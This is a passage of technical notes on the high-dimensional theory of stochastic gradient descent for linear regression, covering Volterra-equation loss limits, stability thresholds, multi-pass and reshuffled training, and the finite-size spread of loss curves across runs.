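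The solution depends on the data only through the eigenvalues and the alignment of the initial error with the eigenvectors, given by the numbers cᵢ². Of these, the kernel uses only the eigenvalues, while F uses both. Rotating the inputs and the weights together changes neither, so two problems with different-looking covariance matrices can have the same curve. Alignment matters most early on. For the same error length, F starts higher and falls faster when the initial error lies mainly in directions with large eigenvalues than when it lies in directions with small ones. The dimension has no separate role, so if the distribution of eigenvalues and the alignment converge as d grows, Ψ converges too.

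Every other quadratic statistic follows from Ψ without a new equation to solve. Its limit is

Ω(t) = q(gradient flow at time t) + ∫₀ᵗ (γ²/d) tr(KT e^(−2γK(t−s))) Ψ(s) ds

If we replace P(W) by Ψ(t) in the noise, as Paquette does in the multi-pass setting, the noise no longer depends on the path of the weights, and W becomes a Gaussian vector centred on gradient flow. Its variance along the i-th eigenvector is the integral in the formula for aᵢ(t). These variances give the covariance assumed in the first simple argument about long random vectors.

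### Tracking all powers of K at once

The derivation above gives the average loss of homogenized SGD. Proving that single runs of SGD follow this average requires control of the whole chain of statistics vᵀKᵐv. Tracking the squared error in each eigendirection works poorly here because a single squared component does not concentrate.

The proofs use the resolvent R(z) = (K − zI)⁻¹ instead, where z is a complex number and I the identity matrix. The corresponding statistic is

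S(z) = ½ vᵀR(z)v = ½ Σᵢ vᵢ²/(λᵢ − z)

where vᵢ is the component of v along the i-th eigenvector. Take z on a fixed closed curve that surrounds all the eigenvalues at some distance. The denominators then never come near zero, and S(z) is a weighted sum over all directions with no sharp dependence on any one of them. Cauchy's integral formula recovers every member of the chain:

½ vᵀKᵐv = −(1/2πi) ∮ zᵐ S(z) dz

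The case m = 1 gives the excess loss and m = 0 half the squared distance to w\*.

The advantage appears when SGD takes a step. In the chain, a step multiplies the matrix by K and so produces a new statistic. For the resolvent, K R(z) = I + zR(z), so multiplication by K yields the same statistic times the number z, plus a term that does not depend on z. The expected change is

d × expected change in S(z) ≈ −2γz S(z) − γ‖v‖² + (γ²/d) P tr(K R(z))

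Both ‖v‖² and P are integrals of S around the curve, so the right-hand side involves only S and the family is closed, as the loss alone was for uncorrelated inputs. Solving for S(z) and integrating z S(z) around the curve gives the Volterra equation again. The term with ‖v‖² integrates to zero because it has no singularity inside the curve.

Collins-Woodfin and Paquette use a slightly larger family to cover statistics whose matrix T does not commute with K. They split each member's change into an expected part and a surprise, as in the uncorrelated proof, and show that the accumulated surprises are of order 1/√d up to a small power of d. The expected parts for SGD and homogenized SGD differ by at most a constant times the largest gap in the family. Gronwall's inequality then bounds that gap.

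The resolvent changes smoothly along the curve, so a grid of about d⁴ statistics approximates the whole infinite family to within 1/d². The bounds must hold for all d⁴ statistics at once, and Doob's inequality is too weak for that many. The proof therefore uses a Bernstein inequality for martingales, which makes each failure less likely than any power of 1/d. Later work applies the same technique to other models, including diagonal linear networks in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026).

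### The comparison theorem

The theorem of Collins–Woodfin and Paquette applies to one-pass SGD with step size γ/d and initial weights of length at most 1. With a probability that approaches 1 faster than any power of 1/d, every step k up to n satisfies

|q(wₖ) − q(W(k/d))| < ‖q‖ e^(Cn/d) d^(−1/2+9ε)

provided n is at most d log d/(8C). Here ‖q‖ is the sum of the largest absolute eigenvalue of T, the length of u and the size of c. The constant C depends on the largest eigenvalue of K, which must stay bounded as d grows, and ε is a small positive number (below 1/36) that also sets how heavy the tails of the data may be. A companion result, which *Convex Quadratics IV* states for Gaussian data, puts the loss of homogenized SGD within d^(−1/2+ε) of Ψ over any fixed interval, up to a constant. Together they place the loss of a single run of SGD close to the solution of the Volterra equation.

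The main requirement on the inputs is that quadratic forms xᵀBx stay close to their mean, in the sense of the Hanson–Wright inequality, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. This holds if x = √K z and the entries of z are independent, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian. It also holds for some random-feature models, which pass the raw data through a fixed random layer before the linear fit. A dataset that SGD samples repeatedly does not meet the condition, and the multi-pass theorem needs different assumptions.

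At the horizon of d log d/(8C) steps, the factor e^(Cn/d) has grown to d^(1/8), and the bound still goes to zero as d grows. Much later it would exceed 1. In scaled time the guarantee therefore extends to (log d)/(8C), which is short in practice. With d = 3200 and C = 1, it is about one unit. (*Convex Quadratics IV* speaks of "exponentially many steps", but its theorem also stops at order d log d.) The theorem applies for any fixed T once d is large enough, but it does not cover a run that continues indefinitely at fixed d. As in the uncorrelated case, the Gronwall bound is pessimistic, and simulations can agree with Ψ for much longer than it guarantees.

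### Stability, noise floor and speed

The total weight of the memory kernel determines whether SGD is stable. Integrating it over all time gives

∫₀^∞ m(t) dt = γλ̄/2

where λ̄ = tr(K)/d is the average eigenvalue. One unit of loss, through the noise it causes, adds γλ̄/2 units later on, and those units cause noise of their own. Substituting the Volterra equation into itself produces one term for each such generation. The n-th is at most F(0)(γλ̄/2)ⁿ, so if γλ̄/2 is below 1 the sum stays below F(0)/(1 − γλ̄/2). If it is 1 or more and the targets are noisy, the loss grows without limit. The stability threshold is therefore

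γ < 2/λ̄ = 2d/tr(K)

(Paquette's lecture notes invert this ratio, and Collins–Woodfin and Paquette's condition lacks a factor of 1/d.) Gradient descent with the same step size γ/d becomes unstable only at γ = 2d/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The noise of SGD imposes a limit that depends on the average eigenvalue instead of the largest, and this limit is much stricter when many eigenvalues are of comparable size.

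Averaging the gradients of B examples in each step divides the kernel by B and raises the threshold to 2B/λ̄. At B = tr(K)/λ_max, this threshold equals the limit for gradient descent, and larger batches should help little more. *Convex Quadratics IV* tested this with d = 1024 and a predicted critical batch size of about 512. The number of updates needed to reduce the excess loss to 0.003 fell in inverse proportion to B up to that size, then levelled off at the number for full gradient descent.

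For large t, F approaches ½σ² and the integral approaches (γλ̄/2)Ψ(∞). Solving for the limit gives the noise floor

Ψ(∞) = ½σ² / (1 − γλ̄/2) = σ²/(2 − γλ̄)

The eigenvalues affect the floor only through their average. At the floor, every aᵢ equals γΨ(∞)/d, so the remaining error has the same variance in all directions even though the inputs do not. Directions with larger eigenvalues receive more noise, but the noise also decays faster in them, and the two effects cancel.

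How fast the loss approaches its floor depends on the whole spectrum. If all eigenvalues exceed some λ_min > 0, we can look for a solution in which the loss approaches its floor like e^(−rt). The Volterra equation then requires the average of γ²λᵢ²/(2γλᵢ − r) over the eigenvalues to equal 1, with r below 2γλ_min. For uncorrelated inputs this gives r = γ(2 − γ), as before. In the limit of infinite dimension, there may be no such r when γ is small. The loss then approaches its floor at the gradient-flow rate 2γλ_min, and the noise raises the curve without slowing its final decay.

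### A worked example

*Convex Quadratics IV* uses a covariance with eigenvalues 1/d, 2/d, …, 1 and randomly rotated eigenvectors. As before, σ = 0.1, the true weights have length 1 and the initial weights are zero. The random rotation spreads the initial error almost evenly over the eigenvectors. For large d the average eigenvalue is ½, so the kernel has total weight γ/4. Training is therefore stable for γ below 4, twice the limit for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. At γ = 1 the floor is 0.005/(1 − ¼), or about 0.0067, while the minimum is still 0.005.

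The following values for γ = 1 come from replacing the sums over eigenvalues with integrals from 0 to 1 and solving the Volterra equation numerically.

| Scaled time t | Gradient-flow loss F | Contribution of past noise | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2550 | 0 | 0.2550 |
| 1 | 0.0792 | 0.0265 | 0.1057 |
| 2 | 0.0334 | 0.0191 | 0.0525 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | 0.0156 |
| 10 | 0.0062 | 0.0024 | 0.0086 |
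| 20 | 0.0053 | 0.0018 | 0.0071 |
| Limit | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 |

The contribution of past noise rises at first, because the loss is high and the steps are very noisy, and then falls along with the loss. Late in training, it comes almost entirely from noise in the targets.

The approach to the floor is slower than in the uncorrelated example. Some eigenvalues are close to zero, so in the limit the distance to the floor falls roughly like 1/t² rather than exponentially. At finite d, the decay eventually becomes exponential, at scaled times comparable to d. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) studies power laws of this kind and uses the same Volterra equation to bound the loss when the eigenvalues follow a power law.

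Directions with small eigenvalues barely affect the loss, but they do affect the squared distance to the true weights. At t = 10 the loss is within 30% of its floor. The gradient-flow part alone contributes at least 0.05 to the squared distance, which is more than seven times the squared distance's floor of about 0.0067. Both statistics follow deterministic curves driven by the same Ψ, but the squared distance takes longer to settle.

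The notes compare this prediction with simulations of SGD. At d = 512, the median loss over independent runs follows the Volterra curve for γ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, including the predicted floors of about 0.0057, 0.0067 and 0.0080. With γ = 1, the band between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the runs shrinks around the curve as the dimension increases from 50 to 200, 800 and 3200. A separate simulation of the full diffusion, including the rank-one noise, also follows SGD, and there the band narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√d, as it did for uncorrelated inputs.

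## Training repeatedly on one dataset

The averages used to derive the one-pass Volterra equation require each example to be independent of the current weights. In multi-pass training, this fails once an example is reused. In the 2022 homogenization paper, Paquette and colleagues instead treat the dataset as fixed and only the choice of examples as random. They prove that large runs still follow a common curve, provided that no single example has too much influence.

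### The theorem

Let A be the n × d matrix whose rows a₁, …, aₙ are the inputs, and let b be the list of targets. The training objective is

f(w) = ½‖Aw − b‖² + (δ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the training loss L(w), and the second is a ridge penalty of strength δ. The inputs here have length about 1, so L is a constant multiple of the average squared error defined earlier. At each step SGD draws an example i uniformly, with replacement, and applies

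wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − γ(aᵢ·wₖ − bᵢ)aᵢ − (γδ/n)wₖ

One unit of scaled time is now n steps. The step-size constant γ may change during training, as long as it is a bounded continuous function of scaled time. Write Γ(t) for the integral of γ from 0 to t, and g for gradient flow on f from the same initial weights. The limits for the training loss and for another quadratic statistic q with matrix T are

Ψ(t) = L(g(Γ(t))) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s; AᵀA) Ψ(s) ds

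Ω(t) = q(g(Γ(t))) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s; T) Ψ(s) ds

K(t, s; T) = (γ(s)²/n) tr(T AᵀA e^(−2(AᵀA + δI)(Γ(t) − Γ(s))))

For a constant γ, the exponent is −2γ(AᵀA + δI)(t − s). (The constant-step formula in the 2022 preprint omits this γ. Paquette and colleagues published the paper in *Mathematical Programming* in 2024.)

These equations have the same form as in the one-pass case, with AᵀA in place of the population covariance. Ψ now describes the training loss, while an Ω describes the population risk, which is one of the other statistics. The noise in each step depends on the errors on the training examples, so the training loss drives the noise in both equations.

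The theorem states that for any fixed time τ and any D > 0 there is a constant C such that

P( |L(w) − Ψ| or |q(w) − Ω| exceeds d^(−ε/2) at some time up to τ, given A, b and w₀ ) ≤ C d^(−D)

for some ε > 0. The numbers n and d need not be proportional, but each must be smaller than some fixed power of the other. For example, n = d² and n = √d are allowed, while n = log d is not.

The probability is conditional on the dataset and the initial weights, so the seed controls only which examples SGD draws. The curves are also specific to that dataset and initialization because they depend on the eigenvalues of AᵀA, the targets (including their noise), and w₀. Two datasets from the same population have slightly different curves, and runs on each dataset concentrate around that dataset's curves. For random data with suitable covariances, Paquette and colleagues also prove versions in which the probability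 covers the draw of the dataset, although Ψ and Ω still depend on the matrix drawn. In standard models with n proportional to d, the curves of separate datasets approach each other as d grows. At finite size, using different datasets adds variation beyond that from the seeds.

### What the dataset must look like

Homogenized SGD relies on an approximation that is easy to justify with fresh data but not with a fixed dataset. The covariance of an SGD step contains the sum of (aᵢ·w − bᵢ)²aᵢaᵢᵀ over the examples. Homogenized SGD replaces each squared error in this sum with the average squared error, which leaves a multiple of AᵀA. This works if the vectors aᵢ with large errors are not concentrated in particular directions, and most of the assumptions are there to guarantee this.

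The role of the assumptions is easiest to see in a case that can be solved by hand, where n = d, A is the identity matrix, and there is no penalty. Each example then involves a single weight. Drawing example i multiplies the error wᵢ − bᵢ by 1 − γ and leaves the other weights unchanged. By time t, SGD has drawn each example about t times on average, with a nearly Poisson distribution, so the expected squared error of each weight is e^(−γ(2−γ)t) times its initial value. The Volterra equation gives the same result, with gradient-flow term L(w₀)e^(−2γt) and kernel γ²e^(−2γ(t−s)). If the initial errors are of similar size, the loss averages over n nearly independent counts, so single runs follow the curve.

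The largest singular value of A and the length of b must stay bounded as the problem grows. The identity matrix satisfies the condition on A, and so does a Gaussian matrix with rows of length about 1 and n proportional to d. The condition fails when all the rows share a large common component, as in raw images where every pixel is positive, because the largest singular value then grows like √n. Dividing A by √n would restore the bound, but any constant step size γ in the rescaled problem would correspond to a step of order 1/n in the original, and the noise would vanish in the limit.

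The sample-side singular vectors of A, which are the eigenvectors of the n × n matrix AAᵀ of inner products between examples, must be delocalized, meaning spread over many examples rather than concentrated on a few exceptional ones. Paquette and colleagues express this through the resolvent R(z) = (zI − AAᵀ)⁻¹, with z on a curve around the eigenvalues. Its off-diagonal entries must be at most n^(θ−1/2) in magnitude, for some θ below ½, and its diagonal entries must all lie within that distance of their average. Independent Gaussian rows satisfy both conditions with high probability. The identity matrix also satisfies them, because its resolvent is a multiple of the identity. No comparable condition applies to the features, so they may be correlated.

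A pair of duplicate examples violates the condition on off-diagonal entries. One such pair would hardly affect the loss on a large dataset, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Examples of unequal length violate the condition on the diagonal, which is more serious. Suppose A is diagonal, with half of its diagonal entries equal to 1 and half equal to 2. The theory's stability threshold is γ = 0.8. But at γ = 0.6, each draw of a longer example multiplies its error by 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4, and the training loss grows exponentially. Large runs still follow nearly the same curve over any fixed time, because the loss is a sum of many nearly independent terms, but that curve is not Ψ. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that the Volterra equation applies.

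**Spread-out targets.** Every entry of R(z)b must also be at most n^(θ−1/2), so the targets must not concentrate on a few examples. Targets that are linear in the inputs plus independent noise satisfy this in the usual random models. The condition fails if A is again the identity, the initial weights are zero and only one target is non-zero. The loss then depends only on how often SGD has drawn that example, so runs differ however large d is. After one unit of time, about 37% of runs have never drawn it and still have their initial loss. Another 37% have drawn it once, which at γ = 0.5 cuts the loss to a quarter of its initial value.

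**Spread-out initial weights.** The corresponding condition on w₀ uses the resolvent of AᵀA. Zero weights always satisfy it. When n is proportional to d, so do weights whose coordinates are random, about 1/√d in size, and independent of each other and of the data. Weights of length 1 with a single non-zero coordinate violate it. With those weights, if A is the identity and the targets are zero, the loss again depends on when one particular example is drawn.

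The last condition is that the statistic's matrix T must not single out any training example. Specifically, aᵢᵀ(R(z)T R(y) + R(y)T R(z))aᵢ must be nearly the same for all training examples, for any z and y on the curve, where R is now the resolvent of AᵀA. The training loss and the squared length of the weights meet this condition if the earlier conditions hold. The population risk meets it when the rows are independent draws whose quadratic forms concentrate, as for Gaussian data, because its T does not depend on the sample. The squared error on one fixed training example, say the first, does not meet it, because T = a₁a₁ᵀ depends only on that example's row. That error jumps whenever SGD draws the example, and with γ = 1, no penalty and an input of length 1, it drops to zero.

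These conditions apply to a given matrix and vector and don't refer to a distribution. Paquette and colleagues call them quasi-random because the data need not be random but must resemble a typical random matrix in these respects. The main theorem uses one example per step. Earlier work by the same group suggests that mini-batches behave the same way, once the time scale is adjusted, if they are a vanishing fraction of the dataset.

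### Where the curves settle

With a constant γ, the noise keeps the weights moving around the ridge solution w_r, which minimises f. As t grows, the training-loss curve approaches

Ψ(∞) = L(w_r) / (1 − (γ/2n) tr[(AᵀA)²(AᵀA + δI)⁻¹])

and the limiting excess of any other statistic over its value at the ridge solution is

Ω(∞) − q(w_r) = (γ/2n) Ψ(∞) tr[T AᵀA(AᵀA + δI)⁻¹]

When q is the population risk, this difference is the excess risk of SGD over ridge regression. The formulas require the denominator to be positive, which gives the step-size bound

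γ < 2n / tr[(AᵀA)²(AᵀA + δI)⁻¹]

Without a penalty, the right-hand side is 2 divided by the average squared length of the inputs. Adding a penalty raises this value a little, because the penalty also damps the accumulated noise. If γ shrinks to zero slowly enough that its integral Γ still diverges, the excess over gradient flow disappears.

The following values use the constants from the simulations with narrowing bands, n = 0.9d and δ = 0.1, where the noise in the targets has squared length 2.25. They assume uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of expected length 1 and true weights w\* of length 1. The traces come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the limiting eigenvalues of AAᵀ for such data. The stability threshold is then about γ = 2.16.

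| | Training loss | ½‖w − w\*‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge solution | 0.141 | 1.455 |
| SGD, γ = 0.4 | 0.172 | 1.482 |
| SGD, γ = 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.523 |
| SGD, γ = 1.6 | 0.539 | 1.783 |

At γ = 0.8, SGD noise raises the final training loss by 59%, but it raises half the squared distance to the true weights by only about 5%. Most of that distance comes from the ridge solution, which has fitted the noise in the targets. Setting all weights to zero would give a smaller value, 0.5, because the ridge penalty is far too weak for this much target noise.

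SGD does not correct the overfitting. If T has no negative eigenvalues, as with any squared-error risk, the integral in the equation for Ω is never negative. In the limit of large d, the population risk of SGD is then at least as high as that of gradient flow at the corresponding time. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette and colleagues conclude that SGD noise provides no implicit regularization in this setting, even when the test data come from a different distribution. They leave open whether the noise helps in non-convex problems.

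In an over-parameterized model with no penalty, the weights can usually fit every target exactly. L(w_r) is then zero, the SGD noise vanishes as the training loss falls, and SGD approaches the gradient-flow solution even with a constant step size γ. One-pass training on noisy targets cannot converge this way at constant γ, because each new target adds new noise.

As in the one-pass case, the theorem does not cover a run that continues indefinitely at a fixed size.

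### The simulations

The narrowing bands described at the start come from ten runs of Gaussian ridge regression at each size, with the constants above and γ = 0.8. The true and initial weights have independent Gaussian coordinates, and the variance of the initial weights is four times that of the true weights.

Paquette and colleagues used the same set-up for the comparison mentioned earlier, in which the expected risk varied more between runs than the training loss did. The theorem gives the same error bound for both statistics, so it neither predicts nor explains this difference. Even so, a single large run follows the predicted risk curve.

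In the captions, Paquette and colleagues do not specify whether the ten runs at each size shared one dataset or each had a new A and b. If the runs shared a dataset and initial weights, the bands would show only the effect of drawing examples in a different order, which is the variation in the conditional theorem. If each run had new data, the bands would also include the differences between datasets. The bands narrow either way, but a reader cannot tell from their width at a given size how much of the spread comes from the order of the examples.

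Paquette and colleagues also tested the predictions on real images, beyond the Gaussian assumptions. They passed 4,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, through a fixed random layer with 2,000 outputs. They then trained only the final linear layer, with a penalty of 0.01 and several learning rates. The training loss followed Ψ, and the risk on the test images followed Ω. Each curve came from a single run, so the experiment tests the predicted centre but does not estimate the spread.

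Another simulation used random features with more weights than examples (n = 0.6d), no penalty and no noise in the targets. At n = 4,800 the test error agreed well with the prediction. In smaller problems, the largest deviations appeared at intermediate times, so checking only the start and end of training could miss the period when the theory is least accurate.

### Sampling without replacement

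Neural-network training usually shuffles the dataset at the start of each pass, or epoch, and uses every example once. The theorem does not cover this scheme, called random reshuffling, because the draws within an epoch depend on each other. Reshuffling can change the common curve and the spread around it.

The identity matrix is an extreme case. With reshuffling, each epoch multiplies every error by 1 − γ exactly once, regardless of order, so an epoch is the same as one step of full gradient descent with step size γ. All runs from the same initial weights therefore have identical weights at the end of every epoch. The loss falls by a factor of (1 − γ)² per epoch, compared with e^(−γ(2−γ)) when SGD draws with replacement. At γ = 0.5, these factors are 0.25 and 0.47.

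In general the order does matter, but part of the cancellation remains. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate the effect for an epoch of M mini-batches. If the weights stayed fixed, the M gradients would average exactly to the full gradient, so their deviations from it would sum to zero. If each deviation has covariance C, the covariance between any two of them must be −C/(M − 1). Each of these correlations is tiny, but together they cancel the total noise over an epoch.

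How much this reduces the variance of the weights depends on the curvature of the loss. In a steep direction, the gradient removes each deviation within a fraction of an epoch, before later ones can cancel it, so the variance is the same as for independent draws. In a flat direction, deviations last longer than an epoch and largely cancel. Kühn and Rosenow find that below a crossover curvature, the variance falls in proportion to the curvature. Using the 5,000 directions of highest curvature in LeNet, a small image classifier, they report loss fluctuations 62% smaller than equal weight variance in all directions would imply. These variances describe fluctuations over time late in one run, so they are only indirect evidence about differences between runs.

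The average path changes less when steps are small. Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova (2024), in *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling*, study the mean weights in least squares, averaged over all orders of fixed mini-batches. With two batches whose sample covariance matrices are W₁ and W₂ and a step size α, one epoch multiplies the mean error, apart from the effect of noise in the targets, by

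I − α(W₁ + W₂) + ½α²(W₁W₂ + W₂W₁)

Two draws with replacement would multiply it by (I − αW)², where W is the average of W₁ and W₂. The two matrices differ by ¼α²(W₁ − W₂)², which is second order in the step size and is zero if the batches have the same covariance. The difference can matter at larger step sizes. Lok and colleagues show that the mean weights may converge to a limit that depends on the step size.

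Convergence bounds show a benefit mainly at very small steps. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considers smooth convex losses, with L₀ the largest curvature of the loss on any one example. For step sizes η up to about 1/L₀, the bound on the expected excess loss after E epochs is, up to constants,

D₀²/(ηnE) + min(1, ηnL₀) ησ₀²

where D₀ is the initial distance from the minimum and σ₀² is the variance of the gradients there. With replacement, the factor min(1, ηnL₀) is simply 1. The bound for reshuffling is thus never worse in order of magnitude, and it is better only if η is below about 1/(nL₀). In the high-dimensional theory, the examples have length about 1 and the step is a constant γ, far above that level. The two bounds then have the same order. They can still hide differences by a constant factor, such as the one in the identity example, and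 they do not describe the spread between runs.

Simulations and measurements point to a smaller spread with reshuffling. In a small example in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023), reshuffled SGD steadily reduces its variance as it approaches the solution, while SGD with replacement keeps oscillating around it. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared many runs of a network with 386 weights on MNIST. All the runs started from the same trained weights, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, and only the sampling rule differed. Reshuffling strongly reduced the variance of the weights between runs, while the mean path stayed close to the one with replacement. The paper measured the weights in selected directions near the end of training, so the result does not establish how much reshuffling would narrow a band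 of loss curves over a whole run.

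## How wide the spread is at finite size

The theorems so far bound the distance between a single run and its limit by roughly 1/√d times an unspecified constant. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, a short calculation gives the constant, and therefore the width that a band of runs should have at each time.

### An equation for the deviation

Take one-pass SGD with step size γ/d, standard Gaussian inputs, Gaussian target noise of variance σ² and fixed initial weights, and magnify the gap between the loss P of a run and its limit Ψ:

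u(t) = √d (P − Ψ)

(In this section u is a number, and q below is a variance, not the vector u and the statistic q(w) of the general definition.)

Two effects move u. One is the feedback described earlier, which pulls u back towards zero at rate γ(2 − γ). The other is the surprise in each step. Write a = x·v for the part of the prediction error that comes from the weights, and e = a − ε for the whole error. In this notation, the exact change in the loss from the earlier calculation is

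−(γ/d) ae + (γ²/2d²) e²‖x‖²

The squared length ‖x‖² equals d up to a deviation of order √d, so replacing it with d does not affect the leading order. What remains is 1/d times −γae + ½γ²e². Let D = 2(Ψ − P\*) be the limiting squared error of the weights. Then a has variance D, e has variance D + σ² = 2Ψ, and their covariance is D. The Wick rule gives

Var(ae) = 2ΨD + D²,  Var(e²) = 8Ψ²,  Cov(ae, e²) = 4ΨD

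and the variance of one surprise is q/d², with

q = γ²(2ΨD + D²) + 2γ⁴Ψ² − 4γ³ΨD

The first term comes from randomness in how much progress a step makes, and the second from randomness in the step's length. The third is negative because a large prediction error increases both the progress, which lowers the loss, and the length, which raises it.

With d steps per unit of scaled time, u gains variance at rate q. For large d the many small surprises add up to Gaussian noise, and

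du = −γ(2 − γ) u dt + √q dB

where B is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. To leading order u is therefore Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance V starts at zero and obeys

V′ = −2γ(2 − γ)V + q

The standard deviation of the loss across runs is √(V/d). Halving it at a given scaled time takes four times as many weights, and so four times as many steps.

### At the noise floor

Once the loss has settled, Ψ = σ²/(2 − γ) and D = γΨ. Substituting these gives q = γ³(2 − γ)Ψ², and V stops changing at ½γ²Ψ². The excess loss is ½γΨ, so

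relative standard deviation of the excess loss = √(2/d)

Both γ and σ cancel, leaving the relative spread of the squared length of a Gaussian vector with equal variance in all d directions. At d = 400 it is 7.1%. The total loss has a smaller relative spread, γ/√(2d), because it includes the constant P\*. At γ = 1 and the same d, this is 3.5%. Bands around the loss and the excess loss from the same runs can therefore look quite different on a relative or logarithmic scale.

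The leading-order formula is accurate at this size. In this model, the mean and mean square of ‖v‖² obey exact recursions at every d, and solving them at d = 400 and γ = 1 gives a spread of 7.08%.

The width also depends on the distribution of the target noise. If the noise is symmetric but not Gaussian, with fourth moment kσ⁴, the variance V at the floor is its Gaussian value multiplied by 1 + γ(2 − γ)(k − 3)/4. At γ = 1 and d = 400, noise that is always +σ or −σ gives a spread of 5.0%, and Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, gives 9.4%. The limit Ψ is the same for all these noise distributions.

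SGD and its diffusion approximations differ in spread at the floor, as they do at the start of training. The diffusion that matches the mean and covariance of each SGD step keeps only the first term of q, and homogenized SGD keeps only γ²·2ΨD. At γ = 1 and d = 400, the relative spread at the floor is 12.2% for the first diffusion, 10% for homogenized SGD and 7.1% for SGD. The three spreads agree when γ is small.

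### Without target noise

If σ = 0, the loss falls towards zero and there is no floor. Each step multiplies the squared error by

1 − (2γ/d)z² + (γ²/d²)z²‖x‖² ≈ 1 − γ(2 − γ)z²/d

where z, the component of x along v, is a standard Gaussian number. The distribution of this factor does not depend on the weights, so the loss is its initial value times a product of independent random factors. Its logarithm is a sum of about td independent terms. Since z² has mean 1 and variance 2, the sum has mean −γ(2 − γ)t and variance 2γ²(2 − γ)²t/d, to leading order. Hence

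relative standard deviation of the loss = γ(2 − γ) √(2t/d)

The equation for V gives the same answer, with q = 2γ²(2 − γ)²Ψ². The feedback shrinks old deviations at exactly the rate the loss falls, so they stay the same size relative to the loss while new ones add to them. At γ = 1 and d = 400, the relative spread grows from 7.1% at t = 1 to 15.8% at t = 5. In absolute terms the band is much narrower at t = 5, because the loss has fallen below 1% of its initial value.

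The formula requires the relative spread to be small, a condition that doesn't hold in very long runs at a fixed size. It is still accurate when the spread is moderate. At d = 50 and t = 5, it gives a relative spread of 44.7%, compared with 44.6% from the exact product of factors.

At equal loss, smaller steps give a smaller relative spread. Reducing the loss by a factor of eᵐ takes a scaled time of m/(γ(2 − γ)), and the relative spread is then √(2γ(2 − γ)m/d). A step size of γ = 1 reaches this loss soonest, but its spread is 15% larger than at γ = 0.5 and 2.3 times as large as at γ = 0.1.

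### The spread over a whole run

With σ = 0.1, γ = 1 and an initial error of length 1, as in the simulations of *Convex Quadratics IV*, the equation for V has the solution

V(t) = 0.490 t e^(−2t) + 0.0099 (e^(−t) − e^(−2t)) + 0.00005 (1 − e^(−2t))

The table gives the resulting spread at d = 400, with the noise-free formula for comparison.

| Scaled time t | Limiting excess loss | Standard deviation across runs | Relative spread | Relative spread if σ = 0 |
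|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.0131 | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0069 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0032 | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.00075 | 9.0% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.00036 | 7.1% | 22.4% |

At first, the run behaves as if the targets had no noise. The relative spread peaks at about 11% between t = 3 and t = 4, when the excess loss is a few times its floor, and then falls to √(2/d). Spreads at another dimension d are √(400/d) times those at d = 400. The feedback already matters at t = 1, when the spread is 0.013, well below the earlier bound of 0.035 for the accumulated surprises alone.

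A band from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a Gaussian extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean. At the floor, the formula therefore predicts half-widths of about 26%, 13% and 6% of the excess loss at d = 50, 200 and 800. At d = 400 it predicts 9% for each of γ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, even though their floors differ. The published bands narrow like 1/√d, as the formula predicts, but the lecture notes don't give their widths, so the bands support the scaling more than the constants. The exact moments are a better test of the constants. All the simulations use σ = 0.1, so they test the noise-free formula only up to about t = 2.

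### Why averaging many runs does not give the limit

Averaging over many runs removes the random deviation u, but at finite d even the average loss over all possible runs differs from the limit Ψ by an amount of order 1/d. This is because the limit drops the small term (2γ²/d)(P − P\*) from the exact one-step formula, and because SGD takes finite steps while Ψ changes continuously.

Without target noise, each step multiplies the average loss by exactly 1 − γ(2 − γ)/d + 2γ²/d². Comparing the product of these factors with e^(−γ(2−γ)t) gives

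average loss / Ψ ≈ 1 + γ³(4 − γ)t/(2d)

The average therefore lies above the limit for every stable step size. At γ = 1, d = 400 and t = 5, the bias is 1.9% and the spread is 15.8%. At the noise floor, the average excess loss exceeds the limit by a fraction of about 2γ/((2 − γ)d), which is 0.5% for the same γ and d.

This bias is negligible for a single run. But the random error in the average of m runs shrinks like 1/√m, while the bias does not shrink as m grows. In the example, the two are equal at about 200 runs at the floor, and at about 70 runs for noise-free targets at t = 5. With thousands of runs, a confidence interval for the mean would probably exclude Ψ, even though the limit theorem holds. A test with that many runs should compare them with the exact average at that d, or use a larger d, since the bias falls faster than the spread as d grows.

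### Smooth inputs, where small steps suppress the noise

The 1/√d law comes from inputs whose entries are independent. In *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance*, Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He (2023) instead consider inputs whose i-th entry is the value at i/d of a random function on the interval from 0 to 1. The covariance between the values at positions x and y is a smooth function A(x, y), so neighbouring entries are nearly equal. A larger d then samples the same function more finely, without adding many new directions.

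The algorithm is again one-pass SGD on a linear model. It takes T steps per unit of time, where T need not be proportional to d, and in the basic case the step size is α/(dT). The error in each weight is of order 1, so x·v is of order d and one step moves a weight by about α/T. Over T steps, these moves add up to order 1. Target noise with standard deviation σ also moves a weight by about ασ/(dT) per step, but in a random direction, so over T steps the noise contributes about ασ/(d√T). The squared ratio of the noise contribution to the order-1 movement is σ²/(d²T), apart from the constant α, and its limit determines how SGD behaves.

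If the ratio goes to zero, the errors follow a deterministic equation, which Balasubramanian and colleagues call the ballistic regime:

∂Θ(s, x)/∂s = −α ∫₀¹ A(x, y) Θ(s, y) dy

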